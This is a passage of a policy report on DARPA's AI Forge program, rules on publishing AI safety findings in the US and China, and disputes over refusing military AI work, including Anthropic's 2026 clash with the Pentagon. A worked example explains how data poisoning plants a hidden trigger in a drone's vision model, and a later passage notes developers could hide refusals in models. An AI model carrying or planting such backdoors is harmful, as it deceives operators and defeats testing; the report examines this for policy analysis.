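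DARPA received nearly 130 responses. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page from the company that runs the program's website, lists 129 participating institutions, including MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and West Point. Stanford and Princeton are not on the list, but they may simply have missed a deadline.

A nonprofit called Riverside Research administers the competition. In each cycle a university may submit one abstract, on one challenge. A governing council chooses which teams present at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university, and the team has 12 months to do the work and demonstrate its results to the council. In June DARPA expected projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more, but the first cycle had a cap of $1.5 million, including labor and overhead. Teams request computing power and access to companies'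 models separately.

Winners should release what they produce under a permissive open-source license. GovSignals says that DARPA prefers Apache 2.0, which lets anyone who has the code copy, change or sell it, and that the government may approve an equivalent. If the code becomes public, anyone can use it, including hospitals and the PLA. However, the license does not require anyone to make the code public, and DARPA's publication terms are separate.

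The rules for people are tighter. Only US citizens and permanent residents may be a project's principal investigator (its leader) or co-principal investigator. In June DARPA expected to apply this limit to all key researchers, but later guidance from GovSignals allows a foreigner on an H-1B work visa to serve as a faculty researcher or technical lead. Every foreign participant needs a separate written justification, a DARPA visitor form and two identity documents, and must be approved before taking part in the pitch phase. These requirements also apply to permanent residents, even those who lead a project.

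A team with no foreign members signs a single form and writes "N/A" in the space for the name. A professor close to a deadline therefore has a reason to leave a foreign student off the project, and the omission would not show in the list of winners.

#### Awards and results so far

According to GovSignals, the first cycle had closed by August 2026. In late August, the program's website still listed no active projects or published outcomes. In November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed the second cycle's challenges but no winners from the first.

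At a pitch event on AI and biotechnology in December 2024, DARPA chose 42 projects and made the awards the same day. AI Forge takes longer because negotiations follow selection. Its projects then run for a year, so results from the first cycle are unlikely before the second half of 2027.

### Does the money steer safety research?

A method that makes an AI system do what its operator wants is valuable for safety when the operator's purpose is acceptable, but it makes harm more reliable when the purpose is harmful. Defense funding could therefore steer safety researchers toward making military systems dependable and away from asking whether anyone should build them.

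DARPA says openly in its report that a focus on security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community" toward capabilities that national security also needs. In practice, its challenges require sandboxes to contain an agent "without degrading mission effectiveness" and automatic interventions to correct it without degrading mission performance. A civilian team might accept a much less capable agent in return for better containment, or conclude that nobody should deploy the agent at all.

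The challenge on continual learning goes further. A system that keeps learning after deployment can adapt to new conditions, but an enemy can gradually corrupt it with misleading data. DARPA's report acknowledges this danger but states that the operational benefits outweigh the risks. Researchers who suspect the opposite could study ways to make such a system safer, but they would have little reason to propose studying whether the military should do without it. The program may therefore produce good defenses without testing whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

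None of the 15 challenges covers when an AI system should refuse its operator or which military uses people should rule out. This is a serious omission for AI safety norms but not evidence of a general Pentagon ban on such research, since DARPA's office-wide call mentioned ethical behavior.

The second cycle has nine challenges in four areas. DARPA added "AI assurance", which concerns justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change. The language is more military than before, and some challenges involve preserving "mission integrity" and keeping authority over agents as mission objectives change. But the list also includes controlling AI systems that carry out research on their own, a problem that worries many civilian safety researchers, so it is weak evidence that the program is drifting away from those researchers' concerns.

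#### The case that industry neglects this work

DARPA defends the program mainly by arguing that private industry underfunds these problems because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. This argument is convincing for some of the challenges. Few commercial customers need an agent that can work across several levels of classified information without leaking it. A company also has little reason to develop ways for outsiders to investigate its models' failures without its help.

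The claim that companies neglect this research is less convincing for other projects, some of which may be better described as subsidies to industry. A company that sells AI agents loses customers if attackers can hijack the agents, and several leading developers already have interpretability teams. Eight of the companies said to neglect these problems helped choose them. DARPA also tells AI companies that the program will let them "leverage the brainpower" of top university researchers.

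Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge at DARPA, argued in NSF's announcement that companies have huge models and computing power, while universities do deep research and train future researchers. He said some risky projects need both and are difficult to pursue in either setting alone. Academic safety researchers often cannot afford to experiment on models as large as the ones companies sell. If AI Forge gives them access to such models, they may find failures that would not appear in smaller ones.

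Research funded for military purposes can also have civilian uses. A method for tracing an agent's failure without seeing inside the model could help a hospital or a transport regulator after an accident. The open-source terms make such reuse easier. But twelve months is a short time for fundamental research, and a team that must give a demonstration at the end has reason to choose a problem it can finish within that time.

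The strength of the steering argument depends on what the researchers would have done without the money. AI Forge adds safety research if they would have left safety for another field, but it replaces one kind of safety research with another if they would have studied how governments misuse AI. Because a list of winning projects is not enough to determine which is true, it would help to compare those projects with the same researchers' earlier work and with the work of teams that applied and lost.

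DARPA clearly intends to steer research, but there is no evidence so far that it has pushed out other safety research. The sums are also modest. DARPA expects to make several awards a year, and even ten at the first cycle's cap would cost $15 million, about 1.3 percent of what the Pentagon spent on university computer science in 2024. The program could still influence more research than it funds, because many more teams will shape ideas around its challenges than will win awards.

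NSF's participation may matter more than the amount of money, because NSF is the largest federal alternative for computer scientists who do not want Pentagon funding. In this program, it is helping to fund an agenda that companies and security agencies agreed on first. NSF still supports other AI research, but if it moved much more of its money into programs like this one, researchers would find it harder to avoid military priorities by choosing a civilian funder.

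## Who decides whether a safety finding is published

DARPA decides when it makes an award whether the project is fundamental research, so an American team it funds learns before starting work whether it will need permission to publish. In China, institutions that handle state secrets must check what their staff publish, regardless of who funded the work. Separate Chinese rules limit what people may reveal about flaws in software products, but it is unclear whether those rules cover AI models.

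### DARPA's two kinds of award

DARPA says papers from unclassified fundamental research are exempt from prepublication review. Researchers choose a journal or conference and submit the paper, and the agency cannot veto publication.

Other DARPA awards forbid "dissemination or publication" of anything the team develops under them without written approval from the agency's Public Release Center. The team must submit its paper at least three weeks before it wants to publish, along with a plain description of about 30 words, the date of the event and the name of its program manager. DARPA's instructions set no deadline for the agency's answer and describe no way to appeal it. Technical reports also get a distribution statement, a label that may restrict them to, for example, government agencies and their contractors.

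This clause covers private warnings as well as papers. Team members may talk to one another and to their subcontractors, but if they discover that someone has tampered with a public dataset of training images, they need approval before warning its other users.

Under its terms for grants and cooperative agreements, DARPA has two options when it wants to fund work that doesn't qualify as fundamental research. It can help the team change the plan until the work qualifies, or it can have the team accept restrictions. DARPA and the team therefore settle whether publication will need approval before there are any results. A team with a fundamental research award can publish even an alarming weakness it finds unexpectedly, unless the government intervenes, while a team with a restricted award needs approval to publish even harmless results.

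DARPA reserves the right to restrict fundamental research when national security requires it, or in rare cases when the work is very likely to reveal how well a military system performs or how to produce technology that is critical to defense.

DARPA's instructions on papers are also confusing. One paragraph exempts fundamental research from approval, but a later one requires teams to request approval for "all material intended for open publication", under a heading that covers both fundamental and other research. The exemption should prevail because it is more specific and cites a standing Pentagon instruction, but a cautious university office might submit the paper anyway. Press releases always need approval, so a team doing fundamental research could publish a paper about a dangerous flaw without permission but would have to wait for permission to issue a press release about it.

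AI Forge fits this policy badly, because DARPA promises that awards for fundamental research will carry no citizenship requirements, yet AI Forge sets them for project leaders. Perhaps DARPA has made an exception only on citizenship and will still let researchers publish without its approval. But if it does not regard the projects as fundamental research, the approval clause could apply to interpretability and control work that civilian developers also need.

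### Controlled information and mixed teams

American officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret according to how much its release could damage national security. Under the executive order on classification that President Obama signed in 2009, they may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

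Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is less restricted than classified information. It covers material that is not secret but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect, such as some technical data about military equipment. Researchers can handle it without a security clearance, but they must keep it on computers that meet federal security standards and share it only for a lawful government purpose. They cannot publish it in a journal until an official releases it.

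The milder contract terms that Corson's panel proposed in 1982 would have let the university make the final decision on publication, but the rules on controlled unclassified information (CUI) do not.

A single project can include work in several of these categories. Suppose a company wins a restricted DARPA award to build a drone's navigation system and pays a university to study how reliably the drone recognizes objects. If DARPA treats the university's part as fundamental research, a doctoral student on the project can publish a new method for testing the vision model. But if the company lends the student flight recordings marked as CUI, the paper cannot include them, and any results that would reveal their contents probably need approval.

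A university can also lead a fundamental research project and hire a company to test its method on a military aircraft under a restricted subcontract. The authors can then wait for approval to publish the whole paper, or publish it without the flight tests. If they omit the tests, readers get a proposed defense without the best evidence on whether it works.

The approval clause applies to information and not directly to people, so a restricted subcontract should not stop everyone on a team from publishing. But someone who works on both the restricted and unrestricted parts of a project has to remember which part each result came from. A university might find it easier to keep foreign students off the whole project, or to send every paper for review.

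### Secrecy review in China

China's legislature revised the State Secrets Law in February 2024, and the revision took effect on 1 May. An English version of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter with "a vital bearing on national security and interests" that officials have identified through a legal procedure. State secrets can cover national defense and science and technology, among other fields. Like the American system, the law has three levels of secrecy based on how much harm a leak would do. Unless other rules provide otherwise, secrecy lasts up to ten years at the lowest level, twenty at the middle one and thirty at the highest, although officials can extend it.

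*China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), a note by the American law firm WilmerHale, criticizes the definition as ambiguous and says it gives officials a lot of discretion. The Central Military Commission decides what counts as a military secret. Officials must publish the detailed lists of secret matters only "within the relevant scope", so a civilian author may be unable to consult the list that applies to a paper. American authors have a similar problem, because many of US agencies' classification guides are not public either.

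The duty to review papers became more explicit in 2024. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) shows that the 2010 version only required institutions to follow secrecy rules when they published information. Article 35 now requires them to carry out a secrecy review of anything they plan to make public. The duty applies to state bodies and to organizations that handle state secrets, which must include universities with classified military contracts. It makes sense to do this review before submitting a scientific paper, since a journal or conference will send the manuscript to outsiders.

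The head of each institution, or people the head appoints, decide how information is classified. The person doing the work proposes a classification, and one of these officials approves it. If an institution thinks a higher authority should decide, it must protect the information before asking. If nobody can agree, the national or provincial secrecy administration decides. A paper whose classification is in doubt can therefore stay unpublished until the question is settled. Under an American fundamental research award, researchers can normally publish unless an official intervenes.

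The law provides for disciplining officials who fail to classify something they should have, or who classify something without good reason, if the consequences are serious. In practice, classifying too much is probably much less risky for them, because a leak can lead to a criminal case, while few people will notice that a robustness paper came out a year late. DARPA reviewers have much the same reason to be careful.

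Graduate students can be prevented from making their own work public. When an institution carries out a secret project for someone else, any results that need classification take the project's classification level. A thesis written for a secret PLA contract could therefore be restricted for a decade or more to people who need it for their work. American students face a milder version of this problem, because placing a thesis written under a restricted DARPA award in an open library would count as dissemination and need approval.

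The law also requires people in posts that involve state secrets to get permission before leaving the country, and it restricts their employment and travel for a set period after they change jobs. They might get a harmless paper through secrecy review and still be unable to present it at a conference abroad.

#### Work secrets

Article 64 adds the category "work secrets". These are matters, other than state secrets, that an institution produces or obtains while carrying out its functions and whose leak would have "certain adverse effects". An October 2023 draft was somewhat more specific, referring to leaks that would disrupt the institution's work or harm national security or the public interest. The final law leaves the handling of work secrets to separate rules and sets no time limit for them, although it does for state secrets.

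It is unclear how much of this applies to researchers. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the category is mainly about government staff. The wording is broad enough to include a university that handles state secrets, but the law doesn't specify whether an ordinary experiment counts as carrying out the university's functions. A laboratory that tests AI models for a ministry is at greater risk, because an official could easily describe its results as the product of government work.

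The Chinese government also issued regulations to implement its state secrets law. The 74 articles, in force since 1 September 2024, set out responsibilities in more detail, according to Xinhua's *China unveils rules for implementing law on guarding state secrets* (2024).

### Do China's rules on software flaws reach AI models?

Since September 2021, a company that provides a hardware or software product for networks in China has had two days to report a security vulnerability in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. Duan and Xie, two lawyers in Beijing, also list limits on people who look for vulnerabilities and publish them:

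- They must not publish a vulnerability before the provider has dealt with it, unless they assess the case with the provider and report it to two ministries.
- When they publish, they must include a way to fix or prevent the problem.
- They must not release tools made specifically for attacks.
- They must not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the provider of the product.
- During major national events, they need approval from the Ministry of Public Security to publish at all.

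Some of these rules resemble good practice anywhere. Security researchers in many countries give a company time to repair its product before they describe the flaw publicly. The requirement to report to a ministry within two days and the limit on telling foreigners are more unusual.

Lawyers and analysts disagree about who has to report. Duan and Xie say the rules only encourage outside researchers to inform the ministry. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, think the duty also seems to cover flaws that researchers find in other companies' code. They cite the case of Alibaba Cloud. Regulators suspended a partnership with the company in December 2021 because it had not reported a flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, still treats the rules as current law and also applies the two-day deadline to network operators.

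Even on the narrow reading, a researcher's finding usually reaches the ministry, because the researcher tells the company and the company has to report it. The ministry then shares the data with the national computer emergency center. Cary and Del Rosso traced the data further, to partner organizations that can see reports in the center's own database. These partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security (China's main civilian intelligence service), a known PLA contractor, and a center at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies hacking attacks and defenses. An organization with access can use a report to repair the product or to break into it.

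China's foreign ministry said the rules aim to prevent leaks and explicitly support giving information directly to product providers, including foreign ones (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Duan and Xie's summary confirms the second point. But support for informing providers does not help a Chinese safety researcher who wants to warn a foreign colleague, since that colleague is not the provider.

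Duan and Xie's summary does not mention AI models. A drone maker sells hardware and software, so if the drone connects to a network, a coding error in the program that runs its vision model should fall under the rules. It is less clear whether a weakness inside the trained model does too, because the code may contain no error.

Companies disagree about what to call such a weakness. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that poisoned training data and adversarial prompts don't fit the definition used by CVE, the standard international catalogue of software flaws. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in what these weaknesses are called. The CVE definition does not bind Chinese officials, and the Chinese security company 360 includes data poisoning, planted backdoors and adversarial attacks in its report on vulnerabilities in large models, *大模型安全漏洞报告*.

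If the rules applied strictly to models, the ban on publishing before the provider has dealt with the problem could hold back a paper on a commercial image classifier indefinitely, because engineers have no complete fix for adversarial attacks. The rules most plausibly cover products on offer, perhaps including the models inside them, but not experiments on a model that nobody supplies to customers. Officials could still interpret them more broadly.

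### One hidden trigger, four routes

A team might be studying a drone's vision model that detects vehicles in aerial images. The model does well on every ordinary test but detects no vehicles when a certain orange and black pattern is in view.

An attacker caused this by pasting the pattern into a small share of the training pictures and deleting the labels that marked the vehicles in them. Training adjusts a model to reproduce the labels it is given, so this one learned to detect nothing whenever the pattern appears. Nobody noticed because ordinary test pictures do not contain the pattern.

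A full paper would explain how the team found the trigger and how others can look for similar ones. It might also print the pattern and name the drone. The method mostly helps defenders, while the pattern would help anyone trying to hide a truck from that drone.

| Source of the money | Who reviews the paper | What can appear | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fundamental award | The journal, but not DARPA | Normally everything | Whether officials would intervene if the military flies this drone |
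| Restricted DARPA award | DARPA's Public Release Center | Whatever it approves in writing | How long it takes and what it removes |
| Chinese civilian grant | The university, if it handles state secrets | Probably the method and tests on public data | Whether the trigger counts as a product vulnerability |
| Chinese military contract | The university and probably the customer | Perhaps a general method, perhaps nothing | The terms and classification of the contract |

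Under the fundamental research award, the researchers decide whether to print the pattern. They might leave it out for safety without any official asking them to. Export law has its own exclusions for published work. The team's position is strongest if it trained the model itself on public pictures. If the Pentagon had supplied a model from a drone in service, the paper would reveal how a military system performs, which is one of DARPA's stated grounds for restrictions. A careful agency would have raised this before making the award.

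The team with the restricted award can immediately warn a drone maker working on the same project, but it needs DARPA's approval to warn a farming company that trained its own drones on the same pictures. DARPA might approve a version without the pattern, which would serve most civilian readers well. It might also refuse while the military checks its own aircraft, and then the people who most need the warning would not know there was one.

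The outcome under the Chinese civilian grant depends on where the model came from. If the team built the model itself, the university's secrecy review is probably the only official check. If the drone is on sale, a cautious team would follow the vulnerability rules. It would tell the maker, which would report to the ministry within two days, and would hold the paper until the maker had retrained the model. Meanwhile, the team could not share the details with a co-author in another country. Reviewers might also see an obvious military use in the pattern and ask a higher authority about it.

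A Chinese military contract for secret work must come with a secrecy agreement, and a paper that revealed the secret part would have the same classification as the contract. But some PLA contracts may involve no secrets. A buyer who advertises a project openly presumably considers at least the subject safe to mention. The university might clear a paper on finding triggers in general that uses public pictures and doesn't mention drones. Its readers might not know that the idea came from military work.

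For this finding, the funding terms matter more than the country. The American team with a fundamental research award and the Chinese team with a civilian grant could probably both publish something useful, while a team doing restricted military work in either country would need permission. The countries differ more in doubtful cases, where an American author with a fundamental research award can point to a written exemption but a Chinese author has to rely on the reviewer's judgment.

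### What researchers publish in practice

Chinese researchers, including some at universities close to the military, do publish on how AI systems fail. At a leading international computer vision conference in 2021, a team from Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons of National Defense, presented a way to compute car camouflage that misleads image-recognition models. The work is similar to that on the orange and black pattern, and secrecy review evidently did not stop its publication.

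*SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in English in February 2025, analyses vulnerabilities in the software that developers use to build and run large language models. The researchers, who work at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and a laboratory of the company 360, argue that earlier safety research concentrated on attacks such as jailbreaks and backdoors and overlooked ordinary flaws in the surrounding software. 360 helped to publish this general study even though its head had in 2017 called software vulnerabilities "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China", according to Cary and Del Rosso.

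These papers show that there is no blanket ban on publishing AI weaknesses. They are much weaker evidence about whether researchers may publish a flaw in a particular product that its maker has not fixed, or results from a PLA contract. The PLA's award notices do not show whether the contracts led to published papers.

Counting published papers would not establish how strict reviewers are. A rising number of Chinese safety papers could mean that reviewers are lenient, or only that more people have entered the field. Any count, in China or the United States, also misses papers that reviewers stopped or authors never wrote. The public tools from DARPA's robustness program show that defense money can pay for open safety work, but not that restricted projects are equally open.

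Software vulnerabilities offer better evidence, because a public database existed before the rules changed. Cary and Del Rosso found that China's national vulnerability database disclosed fewer flaws after September 2021 and stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems in 2022. They think the database was probably waiting for companies to release patches. Some of the missing flaws may have been made public elsewhere, so the drop measures only what this database published. Still, it suggests that a reporting rule can quickly change what outsiders can read. If officials applied the same rules to AI models, a similar gap might appear first in work on commercial systems.

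### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Private companies can also decide to tell their government first. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company, working independently, had discovered weaknesses in some cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics, not in an AI system, so they are not strictly safety findings. But the researchers found them while testing what unreleased models could do, which is an ordinary part of AI safety work.

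The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. In their statement, they named no algorithm but told people to move quickly to NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer family of cryptographic methods based on different mathematics. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

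Anthropic had been far more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most common cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. In December, by contrast, people already relied on the vulnerable cryptography, and replacing it takes months or years. Anyone who learned the method in that time could have used it.

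Secrecy also caused problems. Outside cryptographers could not check the work from the statement, and organizations could not tell which of their systems to fix first. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration coordinated their announcements only after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

It is unclear who made the final decision on what to publish. The companies describe close consultation, which could mean that officials asked them not to publish or that they had already decided not to. The arrangement resembles the cryptographers' voluntary deal with the National Security Agency around 1980, except that the cryptographers sent their papers to a journal at the same time as to the agency.

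The agency was involved again in 2026, and it made the government's first public announcement on 2 December. It protects American communications and also breaks foreign ones, so details of the weaknesses could help it read other countries' messages until they change their systems. The companies do not say which officials received those details. Cary and Del Rosso worry that an intelligence service sees Chinese vulnerability reports before the public does, and that worry therefore applies here too. However, the American companies describe no legal duty to report, while a Chinese company must report a flaw in its own product within two days.

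People in China and elsewhere use much of the same cryptography, and the delay meant they learned of the problem after the American government did. The companies acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good argument for doing the research, but it also implies that withholding the method will work only for a while. Neither company expects to finish moving its own systems before the first half of 2027.

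## Whether researchers, universities and companies can refuse military work

An American researcher who dislikes DARPA's publication terms can turn down the award, and a Chinese researcher can choose not to bid on a PLA tender. Neither has to give a reason, and hardly anyone will notice. Refusing is harder when someone powerful has already asked, or when the refusal is public. Professors, universities and companies are also subject to different laws and risk different losses if they refuse.

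### American researchers

No American law obliges civilian scientists to do military research in peacetime, so refusing usually means not applying for military funding. How much funding they lose depends on who else will support their work. For computer scientists, the main federal alternative is the National Science Foundation.

Benjamin Kuipers, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, has avoided military money for most of his career. In his essay *Why don't I take military funding?*, he recalls that in the 1970s he studied how people and robots learn their way around, and that the sponsors most interested in the work wanted smarter cruise missiles. He refused military funding and switched to medical reasoning for some years, with civilian money.

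Doctoral students have less freedom to refuse military work. If an adviser's military grant pays their stipend, students who object may have to find another adviser and start a new project.

Company employees have little legal protection if they refuse military work. In most states an employer can dismiss someone for refusing an assignment, unless a contract or a specific statute prevents it. The constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private employers. Skilled AI researchers have some bargaining power because they can threaten to leave, and rival companies want to hire them.

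### University bans on secret research

Several American universities refuse classified research on campus. Stanford's faculty adopted such a policy in 1969, after students occupied a laboratory that did secret electronics work for the military. In 1973 MIT gave up its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems. The laboratory continued its military work as an independent company, Draper. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which does classified research away from the main campus.

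University bans on secret research do more to protect openness than to exclude military work. Stanford and MIT still accept Pentagon money for research they can publish, including research the military hopes to use. Such a ban would stop a university from signing a secret contract to test a targeting system, but not from taking a grant for publishable research on making targeting systems more reliable.

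Universities can decline any research grant, but they have less freedom to turn away military recruiters. Under the Solomon Amendment, a university that bars them from campus can lose funding from the Pentagon and several other agencies. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2006.

There is no well-known case of a university losing civilian funding because it declined military research, but officials have used research money to press universities over other matters. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university rejected its demands on governance, hiring and admissions. A federal judge ruled the freeze unlawful that September, but by then laboratories had gone months without the money. A university president would probably consider that risk before publicly refusing military work.

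### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which uses software to find vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage. Analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google supplied some of the software, and many of its employees learned of this only in early 2018. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google should not be "in the business of war". About a dozen resigned.

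That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons. In October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

The employees had no legal right to choose Google's customers. They succeeded because Google needed them and because the Maven contract was small. The Pentagon did not publicly punish the company, and other suppliers, including the data analysis firm Palantir, continued the project.

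Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. That December, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. Google's employees had also lost some of their influence. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying they had disrupted its offices. In 2018 many people in the industry hoped Google's pledge would become a general norm, but it remained a company policy that managers could withdraw.

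### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's refusal in 2026 met a much harsher response. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts neither side disputed.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block a use remotely.

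In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" as a condition of joining GenAI.mil. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

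Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake would be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The objection to autonomous weapons is close to a safety finding, because a developer has tested its system and reports that it is not ready for a particular job. A better model might remove that objection. The objection to surveillance is mostly about what a government could do with a system that works, so it would probably grow stronger as models improved.

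Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on 24 February, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. Thayer argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier reserving control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure what a critical system will do.

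Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It disagreed with the Pentagon over who decides whether a system is reliable enough for a lawful task. The Pentagon knows the operation and the law better than a developer, but the developer knows more about how its model fails.

The Pentagon had already become more suspicious of Anthropic after one of the company's executives questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took the questioning as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and Judge Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

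### What followed the refusal

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin noted that these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

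Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. A formal designation followed on 3 March. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found only one earlier public use of the powers involved, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, and none against an American company.

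More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the measures would affect them. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. The company made this estimate for its own lawsuit, so it had reason to stress the damage. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that the company was still speaking freely. Judge Lin attributed this to her order of 26 March, which had suspended the measures before they took full effect.

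The government still seemed to want to work with Anthropic. On 4 March, two days after writing a memo that called the company a hostile party, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." By April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. A company with a less useful product might have had a harder time.

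### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Congress requires disputes under each to go to a different court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, and it won one and lost the other.

| | Section 3252 of the defense code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
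| Decision | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

Judge Lin also ruled against Trump's order to the other agencies and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. She relied heavily on Michael's memo, in which he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not use a law against saboteurs to punish Anthropic for its criticism.

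The appeals court's majority read the 2018 law more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion at length, reports that the law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that motive is irrelevant. Huamani's Associated Press article, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), reports that the majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to prevent uses the Pentagon considered necessary.

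Part of this dispute is technical. A deployed copy of Claude does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or switch it off. The company can change Claude's behavior only by training a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Judge Lin found that the government's papers did not explain why those tests were inadequate. The appeals court answered that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever, and that Anthropic shapes every new one.

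Testing is a limited safeguard, because a drone's vision model with a hidden trigger can pass every ordinary test. Any developer, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms, could try to hide a refusal in a language model in a similar way. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque.

The majority's reading could also cause problems for safety research. Developers routinely train models to decline dangerous requests. If limiting what a model will do counts as manipulation whatever the motive, ordinary safety training might count too whenever it removes a function that a military customer wants. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaces Anthropic would have to "agree to the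 Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Neither court held that the Pentagon must buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, but they differ on what else the Pentagon may do when a company refuses a contract term. If Judge Lin is right, the company can expect to lose the contract, and it can sue if officials go further to punish its speech. Under the D.C. Circuit's view, an honest refusal can also be enough to exclude the company from other military contractors' work.

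#### How matters stand

In September Michael confirmed that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. The Pentagon said the same month that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. It had removed them from Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google left.

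On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's litigation database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Axios expected the government to appeal the California ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

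MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported in April that federal agencies other than the Pentagon could still work with Anthropic, and that defense contractors could use Claude for anything except Pentagon work.

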